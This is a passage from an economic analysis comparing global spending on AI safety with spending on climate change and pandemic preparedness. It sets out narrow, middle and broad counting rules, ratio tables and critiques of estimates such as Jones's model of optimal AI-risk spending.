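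Under the effect test, by contrast, much of the $1.9 trillion in mitigation finance counts as spending on catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone had catastrophe in mind. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a wind farm avoids makes extreme warming slightly less likely.

### The AI equivalent of a wind farm

Most climate finance buys technology that people already know how to make, whereas most AI safety money pays people to work out how to make AI safe. This alone can make climate spending far larger. Suppose developing a clean power station costs $1 billion, and the world then buys 1,000 of them for $2 billion each. The world would spend 2,000 times as much on buying the stations as on developing them, even though the research made the purchases possible.

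A fair comparison with the full climate total would therefore need an AI equivalent of a wind farm, something people can buy that does the same job as a more dangerous technology. Safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring system don't quite fit, because they make a risky activity less dangerous without replacing it, much as a filter does on a coal plant. Climate Policy Initiative excludes efficiency upgrades to coal plants because they may keep the plants running for longer, and someone who feared that AI safeguards would prolong risky activities could exclude those too. Repairing software before attackers can exploit it, as in Project Glasswing, is closer to climate adaptation, such as building a sea wall.

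The best candidate for an AI equivalent of the electric car is a safer model that a customer chooses over a more dangerous one. Under the rule for electric cars, the customer's whole payment would count as AI safety spending. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. An analyst who accepted that its models were safer than the ones its customers would otherwise have used could count all of that revenue, about twelve times the corrected philanthropic total for the whole year.

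Few people would accept that figure as AI safety spending, with good reason. Engineers can measure how much carbon dioxide a wind farm and a coal plant emit for each unit of electricity, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. A model's sales also help pay for its successor, which may be more dangerous because it can do more. And customers might use the safer model alongside other models rather than in place of them. Wind farms have a milder version of this problem, since the world still invested about $1.2 trillion in fossil fuels in 2024.

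Analysts could count spending on safer products more carefully by adapting a method used for green buildings. Climate Policy Initiative estimates spending on energy efficiency by multiplying the cost of certified green buildings by the extra percentage that green features add, then by the share of those features that saves energy. If independent auditors certified AI systems, an analyst could do a similar calculation. For example, if sales of certified systems totaled $100 billion, meeting the standard added 5% to their cost, and 60% of that extra cost was due to safety, safety spending would be $3 billion.

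## What counts as pandemic spending

Hospitals, vaccine factories and disease laboratories mostly deal with ordinary illness, but countries also need them in a pandemic. Pandemic spending ranges from less than $1 billion to more than $10 trillion a year, depending on how much of this work counts.

| Layer | Available figure | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered or extreme pandemics | US programmes solely against deliberate biological attacks | 2014, requested | $835 million |
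| Biosecurity | All US civilian biodefence programmes | 2014, requested | $6.7 billion |
| Pandemic preparedness | World | 2022 | $230 billion |
| Health security against many hazards | US federal programmes | 2018 | $14.2 billion |
| General health systems | All health spending in the world | 2023 | $10.6 trillion |
| Emergency response | Cost of one major pandemic to government budgets | Not yearly | about $10.5 trillion |

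Three rows cover only the United States, so health security looks smaller than pandemic preparedness even though health security includes chemical and nuclear threats. The first row is the closest available figure for spending on engineered pandemics, but it is old and, as explained below, a poor fit.

### American biosecurity budgets

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published an annual series on US government spending to protect civilians from biological and other threats. Its researchers reviewed agencies' budget documents and asked officials about individual programmes.

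Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $6.69 billion in the civilian biodefence budget proposed for 2014. They sorted the programmes into two groups:

- **Solely biodefence, $835 million (12%).** These programmes deal entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians. One example is BioWatch, a system for the early detection of biological agents.
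- **Several purposes, $5.86 billion (88%).** At least one major element of each programme concerns biodefence, but the programme also has other aims. Examples include grants that help hospitals cope with a surge of patients in any disaster, and research on biological weapons that also covers ordinary infections.

The 12% is twice the share that GAO found for programmes mainly about climate change, even though Sell and Watson used a stricter test, counting only programmes whose sole focus was biodefence. GAO's kind of test would also count a programme that was nine-tenths biodefence, so applying the same test to both would probably widen the gap.

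Much of the $835 million also has little to do with pandemics. Anthrax, a major concern of biodefence planners, rarely spreads from person to person. Pandemic flu does spread this way, but the series left out money specifically for it. To estimate spending on engineered pandemics, an analyst would have to remove the anthrax work and add part of the flu money and the basic research.

The share also varies sharply from year to year, falling from 34% in 2009 to 8% in 2010. This is mostly because Project BioShield, a fund for buying medicines and vaccines against biological weapons, received $2.2 billion in 2009 to use over five years. Sell and Watson warn that the fund's allocation in a given year doesn't show how much it spent that year. The same problem applies to multi-year AI safety grants.

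The following year's article widened the subject from biodefence to health security and began sorting programmes by hazard. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) describes five categories:

- biosecurity, covering attacks on civilians and accidental releases
- radiological and nuclear security
- chemical security
- pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases
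- multiple hazards and general preparedness

The Trump administration asked for $13.6 billion for nearly 200 programmes in 12 departments. The multiple-hazard category made up 56% of this, or about $7.6 billion. That leaves about $6 billion for the other four categories, so programmes specifically about biosecurity or epidemics must have accounted for less than that. The total request was also lower than the researchers' estimate of $14.24 billion for 2018, when Congress had rejected many of the administration's proposed cuts.

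More recent American figures cover different sets of programmes. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports on a July 2026 health department plan that covers pandemics, antibiotic resistance, and chemical and nuclear threats. If funding stays flat, the agencies will have $20 billion for 2027–29, or about $6.7 billion a year. They asked for $53.5 billion. Leader's Edge (2025), a trade magazine, put the combined funding of the federal organisations involved in biodefence at more than $20 billion in 2024, but some of those organisations also do plenty of other work.

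Multi-year requests like the health department's are easy to misread. The post *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* treated a five-year, $88.2 billion White House request as one year's biosecurity budget, as a commenter pointed out. The request came to about $17.6 billion a year, and it was still only a request.

New labels may soon make pandemic spending even harder to count. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that health officials and drug company executives at the World Health Summit in October 2026 urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a national security asset. If governments agree, a total based on labels could show a sharp rise in biodefence spending even though the same people are still monitoring the same diseases. The British AI Safety Institute's change of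 name creates the opposite error, an apparent fall in AI safety spending.

### Tracking preparedness worldwide

The OECD, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank have estimated that the world spent $113 billion on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response in 2016, $267 billion in 2021 and $230 billion in 2022. *Closing the Deal* (2025), a report by the G20 High Level Independent Panel of health and finance experts, gives these totals.

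The last two totals include a lot of money for Covid-19. The world spent just over $100 billion a year from 2016 to 2020, and the panel calls 2021 and 2022 a relatively high-water mark, so a normal year's total is probably well below $230 billion. The newest figures, in the OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities*, also show a decline, from an average of nearly $140 per person in OECD countries in 2021 to $101 in 2023.

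The OECD's count is much broader than the Johns Hopkins series because it includes some immunisation programmes, disease surveillance and national laboratories. The OECD puts American spending at $279 per person in 2023, or roughly $93 billion for about 335 million people. That is more than six times the Johns Hopkins figure for 2018. Higher prices and the pandemic explain part of the difference. The Johns Hopkins series also counts only federal money, while the OECD includes private spending, which makes up about 15% of preparedness spending in rich countries.

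Estimates for poorer countries are less settled. The G20 panel says lower-middle-income countries spent $2.60 per person in 2022, while the OECD's newer figure for the same year is $5.50. For high-income countries, the newer figure is lower, at $96 instead of $122. The OECD may have revised its data or averaged the countries differently. Either way, the panel has good reason to ask for an annual tracker of pandemic spending.

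International funding is counted separately. *Follow the money* found that donors paid out more than $165 billion for preparedness and health capacity between 2016 and 2022, or about $24 billion a year. Its researchers could match only about half of this, roughly $12 billion a year, to the specific abilities WHO evaluators look for when assessing a country's readiness for an outbreak.

### The preparedness gap

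The G20 High Level Independent Panel's best-known figure comes from *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), which called for at least $75 billion in additional international money over five years, or $15 billion a year. The panel said this would at least double existing international spending, which implies that it put that spending at $15 billion a year or less. That is close to the $12 billion that could be matched to specific abilities in the later count.

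In 2025 the panel kept the $15 billion and added two benchmarks. It said every country should spend 0.1–0.2% of its GDP on preparedness, which comes to $110–220 billion a year worldwide, including the $15 billion. It also said richer countries should spend 0.5–1.0% of their defence budgets, or $12–25 billion, on biological threats.

By the panel's own figures, the world spent more in 2022 than the upper end of the GDP benchmark. The panel still considers preparedness badly underfunded, partly because rich countries do most of the spending and partly because the Covid-19 money is running out. A world total can therefore look adequate while most countries fall short. The World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund after the panel's first report to help poorer countries. The panel wanted it to raise $10 billion a year, but it had awarded only $885 million in grants when *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris,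 Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the panel's work.

Von Agris and colleagues doubt that the world needs the extra money. They argue that recorded outbreaks have increased largely because laboratories have better tests, and that the panel's estimate of the cost of a pandemic assumes lockdowns. They also point out that malaria, which kills people every year, gets only about $3.9 billion. The Brownstone Institute, a think tank known for opposing lockdowns, funded their research, but the point about better tests is reasonable.

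This dispute is about how much countries should spend, so it doesn't change the total for what they do spend. Treating the $15 billion gap as a budget would be like measuring climate finance by the $6.2 trillion that Climate Policy Initiative says the world needs.

### The treaty and the restaurant

In contrast to these large totals, Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

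This is good evidence about one institution. The money pays for meetings and a few staff, who can't inspect laboratories or investigate whether a country is secretly making weapons. People who want inspections and investigations under the treaty can fairly say that its members have provided almost no money for them, although inspections would also need the members' agreement.

The figure leaves out nearly all spending on the risk. Governments try to prevent biological attacks mainly through their own defence, intelligence and health agencies. Sell and Watson list, for example, one US Defense Department programme that works with other countries on laboratory security, disease surveillance and biological research. Its proposed budget for 2014 was $306 million, about 220 times the treaty's.

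Treating the treaty's $1.4 million budget as the total for biological risk would also make that risk look far more neglected than AI, because the corrected total for AI safety philanthropy in 2026 is $1.36 billion, almost 1,000 times as large. It would be fairer to compare the treaty's budget with that of one international body that deals with AI.

Ord's comparison also doesn't depend on his view of the danger. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* disputes his arguments for a high existential risk from biology, but a reader who agrees with that criticism could still think the treaty needs more staff.

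### Prevention and response

Preventing a pandemic can mean stopping an animal virus from infecting people or keeping a dangerous virus from escaping a laboratory. Preparedness adds what countries will need if prevention fails, such as stockpiles and vaccine factories. Response is what they pay for once an outbreak has begun.

Prevention usually gets the least money. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (2026), an article in Health Policy Watch, cites an estimate that it would cost about $20 billion a year to reduce deforestation, regulate the wildlife trade more tightly and monitor the places where viruses are most likely to jump to people. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, told a meeting in Berlin that prevention is politically difficult because its success "is measured by the crisis that never happened".

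Governments raise money much faster in an emergency. Devex's *G-20 panel call* reports the panel's estimate that a major pandemic can cost government budgets 700 times the proposed $15 billion, or about $10.5 trillion. This excludes lost output, which is a harm rather than spending. Much of the money pays for things other than fighting the disease, such as the support for workers and businesses that governments spent heavily on during the Covid-19 pandemic.

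Because this cost comes all at once, it is hard to compare with a yearly budget. One solution is to spread it over the expected time between pandemics. The OECD cites a 2–3% chance each year of a pandemic like Covid-19, so the average yearly cost is

$10.5 trillion × 0.02 to 0.03 = $210–315 billion

which is about as much as the world spent on preparedness in 2022. An analyst who used only the figures for 2020 would get a far larger number, and one who used 2019 would get almost nothing.

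No AI accident has yet led to a full-scale emergency response. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in affected one company's training, and no government has had to pay wages across a whole economy because of an AI accident. An analyst who counts pandemic response should count AI response too, so that the definitions match, but the AI amount would be tiny. Leaving response out of both totals is better for judging how much people do to avoid a disaster, because spending on the response to an AI catastrophe would make AI safety look extremely well funded even though prevention had failed.

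Response and prevention can overlap in smaller outbreaks. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed 3,924 people by late September 2026, and there was no licensed vaccine for the strain. Treating the patients is a response to that epidemic, but stopping the virus from spreading to other countries could also prevent a much worse outbreak. In June the G20 panel's co-chairs called for urgent financing for tests, treatments and vaccines. The National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High-Level Independent Panel on Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* noted that there was still no standing way to fund many of these tools for Ebola and related viruses. Under the effect test, some of this emergency money would count as pandemic prevention. Repairing software flaws after a minor AI-assisted attack could count as AI safety spending for the same reason.

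### Hospitals and ordinary vaccines

International organisations treat ordinary health care as part of pandemic preparedness. The World Bank and WHO's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture and financing needs* (2022) lists "resilient health systems" among the elements of preparedness, and Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, argues in *5 Ways to Go from Firefighting to Future-Proofing* that stronger immunisation systems help keep outbreaks from becoming global crises. But almost nobody would call all health spending pandemic spending. It totalled $10.6 trillion in 2023, about a tenth of the world's GDP, according to WHO's *From Surge to Slowdown* (2025).

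General health services can help protect against pandemics. A clinic that treats malaria may also be the first place to notice a new disease, and a country needs nurses to give people a pandemic vaccine. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a World Bank estimate that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. If that is right, some general health spending easily passes the effect test. But $3.4 billion is only about 0.03% of what the world spends on health, so the estimate supports counting a few basic services but not health spending as a whole.

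The extra-cost rule gives a similar answer. If a hospital costs $100 million a year to run, and would cost $98 million without its isolation ward and spare ventilators, only the $2 million difference counts. The world's preparedness total of $230 billion also happens to be about 2% of all health spending, but the OECD and its partners calculated it by counting types of service, not extra costs.

Vaccines for ordinary disease are a harder case, because they can make up a large part of a preparedness total. *Analysing Global Immunisation Expenditure*, from the British health economics institute OHE, found that ten mostly rich countries spent an average of 0.08% of GDP on immunisation between 2016 and 2022. If a country spending that average counted all its vaccines as preparedness, they alone would bring it to four-fifths of the G20 panel's lower benchmark of 0.1%. Immunisation was also the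 largest item in the international funding that *Follow the money* tracked, and its share rose from 15% in 2021 to 40% in 2022 because of Covid-19 vaccination.

Broad definitions can hide a shift of money from one purpose to another. Chalkidou, a health financing director at the WHO, has raised the possibility that aid for preparedness is crowding out aid for health systems. Preparedness aid grew by about 32% a year from 2020 to 2022. If a donor closes a maternity clinic to pay for a virus laboratory, a spending total that includes all health care stays the same, while a total limited to preparedness goes up.

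Hospital spending most resembles spending on ordinary cybersecurity and technical support. Companies need both services every day, and both would help them recover from a serious AI-assisted attack, but companies spend hardly any of the money for that reason. Routine vaccination is more like testing commercial AI products for everyday faults. Both protect people from common harms and keep trained staff and equipment ready for rarer, more dangerous ones. An analyst who counts measles vaccines as pandemic spending should therefore count a bank's checks on its customer-service chatbot as AI safety spending.

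## How far the ratios move when the definitions change

The world spends about 1,500 times as much on climate change as on AI safety if the climate total includes every solar farm and electric car and the AI total includes only philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risk. If both totals include only work aimed at catastrophic risk, AI safety may get slightly more. The ratio of pandemic spending to AI safety spending changes less, by a factor of about 700.

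### Three counts of each risk

The same three counting rules can apply to all three risks. A narrow count includes only work whose main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. A middle count adds work with several purposes if the spender doesn't expect to earn the money back. A broad count adds the full cost of commercial and routine work that is labeled with the risk's name or plausibly lowers the risk.

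| Yearly spending, 2026 dollars | AI safety | Climate | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $1.36 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Middle | $3.3 billion | $160 billion | $33 billion |
| Broad | $15 billion | $2,100 billion | $260 billion |

For AI, the narrow figure is the corrected philanthropic total for 2026. The middle figure adds $1.6 billion for safety research inside companies and about $0.3 billion for other work plausibly aimed at preventing catastrophe. The $1.6 billion is three times the central estimate for Anthropic, assuming that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend as much. The broad figure includes the industry's high estimate of compliance costs, all content moderation at two large platforms, and investment in companies that sell safety products.

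The narrow climate figure comes from two American programmes, on polar ice and climate modelling. The middle figure combines philanthropy with climate finance from governments' own budgets. The broad figure is the world total for climate finance, which Climate Policy Initiative expects to have grown by 2–3% in 2025, compared with 30% in 2021. Another year of 2–3% growth would bring the total to about $2.1 trillion in 2026.

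The pandemic figures cover American programmes aimed only at deliberate biological attacks, all American civilian biodefence, and preparedness worldwide. The worldwide figure dates from 2022 and includes Covid-19 money, so it is probably too high for 2026.

Three of the nine figures cover only the United States: narrow climate, narrow pandemics and middle pandemics. Each is multiplied by 3.5 to estimate global spending, which assumes that the rest of the world spends the same share of its GDP. This probably overstates global spending, because the United States spends heavily on both climate science and biodefence. Older figures also include a rough allowance for American inflation, from 6% for 2024 to 40% for 2014, but none for real growth or cuts in spending since then.

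### One ratio step by step

The middle ratio for climate takes five steps:

1. Government budgets supplied $140 billion of climate finance in 2024. Adding 6% for inflation gives $148 billion.
2. Climate philanthropy came to $9–15 billion in 2023, by Coefficient Giving's estimate. The midpoint is $12 billion, or $13 billion after inflation.
3. The climate total is 148 + 13 = $161 billion, or about $160 billion.
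4. The AI total is 1.36 + 1.61 + 0.33 = $3.3 billion.
5. The ratio is 160 / 3.3 ≈ 48, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude.

The climate total leaves out development banks and state-owned companies because they often lend and invest commercially, but including them would also be reasonable. The Policy Center for the New South puts the private share of climate finance at 66% in 2024, which leaves roughly $680 billion of public money. Counting all of that public money would raise the ratio to about 220.

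The estimate for Anthropic assumes that half of its compute spending goes to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that at least 73% of one leading company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, based on the company's 2026 accounts. If 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and the other two companies matched it, the AI total would be $4 billion and the ratio would be 40.

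### The ratios

Each number below is spending on the other risk divided by spending on AI safety. Bold marks the matched pairs, where spending on both risks is counted by the same rule.

| | AI, narrow | AI, middle | AI, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, narrow | **0.74** | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Climate, middle | 120 | **48** | 11 |
| Climate, broad | 1,500 | 640 | **140** |
| Pandemics, narrow | **3.0** | 1.2 | 0.27 |
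| Pandemics, middle | 24 | **10** | 2.2 |
| Pandemics, broad | 190 | 79 | **17** |

The climate ratios span 4.4 orders of magnitude, from 0.07 to 1,500, and the pandemic ratios span 2.8. Among matched pairs, the ranges shrink to 2.3 orders of magnitude for climate and 0.8 for pandemics.

The ratios depend most on how climate spending is defined. Going from the narrow to the broad definition multiplies the climate total by 2,100, the pandemic total by 63 and the AI total by 11. Using equally broad definitions for climate and AI therefore doesn't produce a stable ratio between them, because broadening the definition adds far more climate spending than AI spending. The broad climate total includes wind farms and electric cars, which people have bought for years, and there is no comparable market in products that replace dangerous AI.

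The choice of year matters about as much as the definition of AI safety. McAleese's $111 million for 2024 is a twelfth of the narrow count for 2026, and climate finance in 2024 was about 18,000 times McAleese's figure. Narrow counts for the same year can also differ. For 2025, PierreChuzeville uses a "strict" AI safety total of $220 million, while the rows of Manifund's bulletin add up to $566 million. Forecasts for the current year also change. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin forecast that Longview Philanthropy would give $350 million in 2026, a figure reached mostly by doubling Longview's growth in the first half of the year. The November edition lowered the forecast to $200 million.

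Some people would add ordinary cybersecurity, about $70 billion, to the broad AI count. That would raise the count to $85 billion and lower the broad pandemic ratio from 17 to about 3. But anyone who includes everyday network security should also include everyday health care in the pandemic count. World health spending is about $11.6 trillion in 2026 dollars, or 136 times $85 billion.

The electric-car rule counts the whole price of a cleaner product. Applied to AI, it would count all sales of any model that is safer than its rivals. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and, according to Mowshowitz, $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. Adding all of that revenue to the AI total, while leaving out cybersecurity, would cut the broad climate ratio from 140 to 32. No plausible addition would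 make the AI total match the $2.1 trillion.

### When AI safety comes out ahead

Among the matched pairs, AI safety gets more money than climate only in the narrow one. That lead is small, rests on two American programmes from 2017, and would disappear if the world spent just 40% more than estimated on research into extreme warming. Without the multiplication by 3.5, the narrow ratio for pandemics would also fall below 1, to 0.86.

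A better reason to distrust the reversal is that it leaves out indirect spending. Direct spending pays for work by people who are trying to reduce the risk. Indirect spending reduces the risk although the spender mainly wanted something else, such as cheap electricity. One way to combine them is

E = D + e × I

where D is direct spending, I is indirect spending, and e is how much a dollar of indirect spending does compared with a direct dollar. The narrow count can stand in for D, and the difference between the broad and narrow counts for I.

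| Value of an indirect dollar (e) | Climate ratio | Pandemic ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 11 |
| 1 | 140 | 17 |

AI safety stays ahead of climate only if an indirect dollar is worth less than about 1/5,800 of a direct one. That is hard to believe of climate finance. Indirect dollars pay for wind farms, which cut emissions, while the satellite in the narrow count only measures ice, so an indirect climate dollar could even do more than a direct one.

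The table assumes that e is the same for every risk, which is unlikely. Most content moderation probably does almost nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. If indirect AI spending is worth less than indirect climate spending, the true ratio is higher than the one shown.

### The 8,000-fold gap with military spending

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* compares American military spending of about $800 billion with worldwide AI safety spending of $0.1 billion, a ratio of about 8,000 to 1. Knight Lee, the letter's one listed signatory, took the safety figure from the bottom of a range of $0.1–0.2 billion based on McAleese's work. Using the top of the range would have halved the ratio to about 4,000 to 1. Counting only the American government's spending on AI safety would have raised it. Lee put the budget of the US AI Safety Institute at $10 million, which makes American military spending about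 80,000 times as large.

The figure of 8,000 is now out of date. Lee's more exact figure for military spending in 2024, $820 billion, is about $870 billion in 2026 dollars, or 640 times the narrow count of AI safety spending.

Lee also inferred what officials must believe about AI risk, assuming that military threats to a powerful country are no worse than an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing 8% by 8,000 gives an implied estimate of 0.001% for AI. Lee argued that an official with such a low estimate must be 99.95% sure of never adopting the experts' estimate of 2%. If the official thought there was a chance p of studying the matter further and settling on 2%, their estimate today should be at least p × 2%. An estimate of 0.001% therefore requires p to be no more than 0.05%.

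The same steps give much less striking answers with newer and broader counts.

| AI safety spending | Military ratio | Implied chance of AI catastrophe | Implied certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion, as in the letter | 8,000 | 0.001% | 99.95% |
| Narrow, $1.36 billion | 640 | 0.013% | 99.4% |
| Middle, $3.3 billion | 260 | 0.03% | 98.5% |
| Broad, $15 billion | 58 | 0.14% | 93% |

Being 93% sure that the experts are wrong is an ordinary opinion, unlike being 99.95% sure. Even so, 0.14% is about a fifteenth of the 2.1% that Lee cites as the median estimate of superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). Lee's complaint therefore still holds under a broad count of safety spending, if the rest of the argument is sound.

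A whole military budget is itself a broad count. If a tenth of it goes to preventing catastrophe, the narrow ratio is 64.

Several commenters disputed the letter's reasoning rather than its figures. One pointed out that a budget ratio shows only how useful officials think each kind of spending is, including for winning votes. Another argued that governments know what to buy for their armies but not how to buy AI safety, and that budgets need concrete plans. Lee replied that a country whose tanks had become useless against drone swarms would not cut its military budget just because nobody had found a defence yet. Lee also argued that even a 50% chance of wasting the money would only halve its expected value, which hardly matters to an argument about factors of thousands.

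That reply answers uncertainty about whether any solution exists. It is less convincing when too few people can use the money, because doubling a budget may then buy little extra work for years. Lee was also answering the worry that more attention to AI safety would speed up AI. Lee calculated that an extra $1 billion for each would multiply alignment funding by five to ten but raise capability spending by less than 1%. Adding $1 billion to the narrow count for 2026 would less than double the AI safety total.

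### Is AI safety underfunded by three orders of magnitude?

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) argued in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the world spent in 2024. The post put actual spending at just over $100 million and took the desirable amount, $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, from work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones.

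The post gives Jones's range as 1–8% of GDP, but the $1.5 trillion it uses for the upper end is only about 5% of American GDP. At 8%, the multiple would be about 23,000.

#### How Jones gets his figure

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, and the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Jones treats this lost output as money "spent" to avoid death. He argues that people might reasonably give up a similar amount to reduce the risk from AI, which many experts consider at least as large.

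His main argument uses the value that American agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. The right budget also depends on how well spending works. Jones's basic formula is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing δ, the risk of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which δ falls when spending rises by 1%. With η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180, the formula gives 1.8% of GDP.

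The full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of runs and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. None of these results includes any value for future generations. Giving some weight to a future population as large as today's raised the average to 18.4%.

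#### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8% is hard to square with Jones's own value of life. Spending that share for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values the lives at stake ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption per person, so cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth

0.0033 × 120 ≈ 0.4 years of GDP

or a quarter of the cost. The length of a period seems to cause the mismatch. The model credits ten years of spending with ten years' worth of risk reduction, but weighs the cost as if it fell in a single year.

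Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect on optimal spending as dividing the risk by ten. A 1% risk then justifies no spending, which is Jones's result for a 0.1% risk. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, his result for a 0.5% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates weren't limited to the next ten years. His case for very large budgets may therefore hold for readers who accept such estimates, but it doesn't follow from a 1% risk under his baseline assumptions.

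The simpler formula holds up better under the same correction, which reduces its result from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion. That is 41 times the narrow AI count, or 1.6 orders of magnitude more.

#### Whether a broader count closes the gap

Even on Jones's original figures, the gap has shrunk since the forum post. One percent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion, as Gilson (2026) noted in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school.

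| Target for US spending | Times AI, narrow | Times AI, middle | Times AI, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP, $310 billion | 230 | 94 | 21 |
| 8.1% of GDP, $2.5 trillion | 1,800 | 760 | 170 |

The gap exceeds three orders of magnitude only with the higher target and the narrow count together. At 1% of GDP, it is 2.4 orders of magnitude on the narrow count and 1.3 on the broad one. Even adding ordinary cybersecurity and all of Anthropic's revenue would bring AI safety spending to about $135 billion, less than half of 1% of American GDP.

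These comparisons also measure global spending against a US target. If the target were 1% of every country's GDP, it would be about $1.1 trillion, and each gap would be 3.5 times as large.

Another economic model supports the same conclusion. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate that a planner who put the risk at around 1% would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They compare a world with risky AI to one in which this yearly payment guarantees a good outcome. The result is therefore the most the planner would pay for guaranteed safety, and it doesn't show how much to spend on research that might fail.

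A commenter on the forum post also objected that some health charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. AI safety spending could therefore pass Jones's test and still save fewer lives than the same money would elsewhere. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was addressing governments, which already use the $10 million figure to judge safety rules at home.

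#### Lost output as spending

Using the Covid-19 losses as a benchmark also mixes economic losses with budgeted spending. Four percent of today's American GDP would be about $1.2 trillion, nearly five times the broad count of pandemic spending for the whole world. Nobody chose that figure in advance, and Jones says there is little sense that it was the right amount. Much of the loss came from people staying at home to protect themselves, which doesn't appear in any health budget.

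If pandemic spending includes lost output, AI safety spending must include it too for the definitions to match. The closest equivalent is the value customers lose when a company slows down or moves computing power from serving them to safety research. Gan models this trade-off for a single company during an 18-month rush towards very capable AI. In the main scenario, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received in that time, equal to about two months of service at the period's average level. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, two months of service is worth about $11 billion, or eight times the narrow AI count.

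In one of Gan's scenarios, spending that computing power on safety early, while it is worth least to customers, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. These probabilities come from judgements built into the model, not from data. But the example shows that slowing down could cost far more than all current AI safety grants and still add nothing to an ordinary count of safety spending.

### Choosing a count to fit the question

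The best count depends on whether someone wants to know if a risk is neglected, if it gets enough money, or if a particular spender has kept a promise.

A measure of neglect should count direct spending in full and weight indirect spending by how much it helps. A donor who ignores wind farms will overestimate the need for climate money, and ignoring safety research at AI companies has the same effect for AI grants. If an indirect dollar is worth 1–10% of a direct one, weighted spending on climate is 15–77 times that on AI safety, and weighted spending on pandemics is 4.5–11 times.

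Judging whether a risk gets enough money requires comparing all the spending that lowers it, whatever the motive, with what is needed, not with spending on another risk. The amount needed also has to be one the field can use. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, donors offer AI safety $6.84 billion a year in 2028, but the field can spend only $0.92 billion of it well. Even in 2035, the field can absorb just under $15 billion, about a twentieth of the $310 billion (1% of American GDP) that Jones would spend. These limits look too strict, because the narrow count for 2026 is already higher than the model's figure for 2028. Still, a shortage of trained people is a good reason to treat $310 billion as a distant target instead of next year's budget.

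A rule for holding a company or government to account should be hard for the spender to game, even if it leaves out useful work. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, a company uses 66% of its compute for capability research and 4% for other research. It could meet the one-third target by relabelling 29% of its capability research as safety, without changing any experiments.

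The safety share alone also doesn't show where extra safety compute came from. The company in Gan's model starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. It could raise safety to 15% by taking compute from customers, which leaves capability research at full speed, or from capability research, which slows that research by about 11%. Anyone checking a promise to slow down would therefore need to see the capability share as well. Gan finds that committing to a fixed safety share in advance has little downside in the model, unless the safety work also advances capability.

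#### Narrow or broad

Supporters of narrow counts can say that a stated main purpose is clear evidence of intent and leaves little room for relabelling. A narrow total also doesn't grow just because an industry does. Abraham and colleagues found that domestic spending by private investors and households drove about 70% of the growth in mitigation finance since 2019. The rising climate total therefore mostly reflects a growing market for solar panels and electric cars rather than rising concern.

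The counterargument is that cutting emissions has the same effect on the climate whatever the motive. Solar power became cheap enough that people buy it for commercial reasons, and a count that excludes it on those grounds leaves out one of climate policy's greatest successes. A narrow count of AI safety spending would leave out RLHF on the same grounds.

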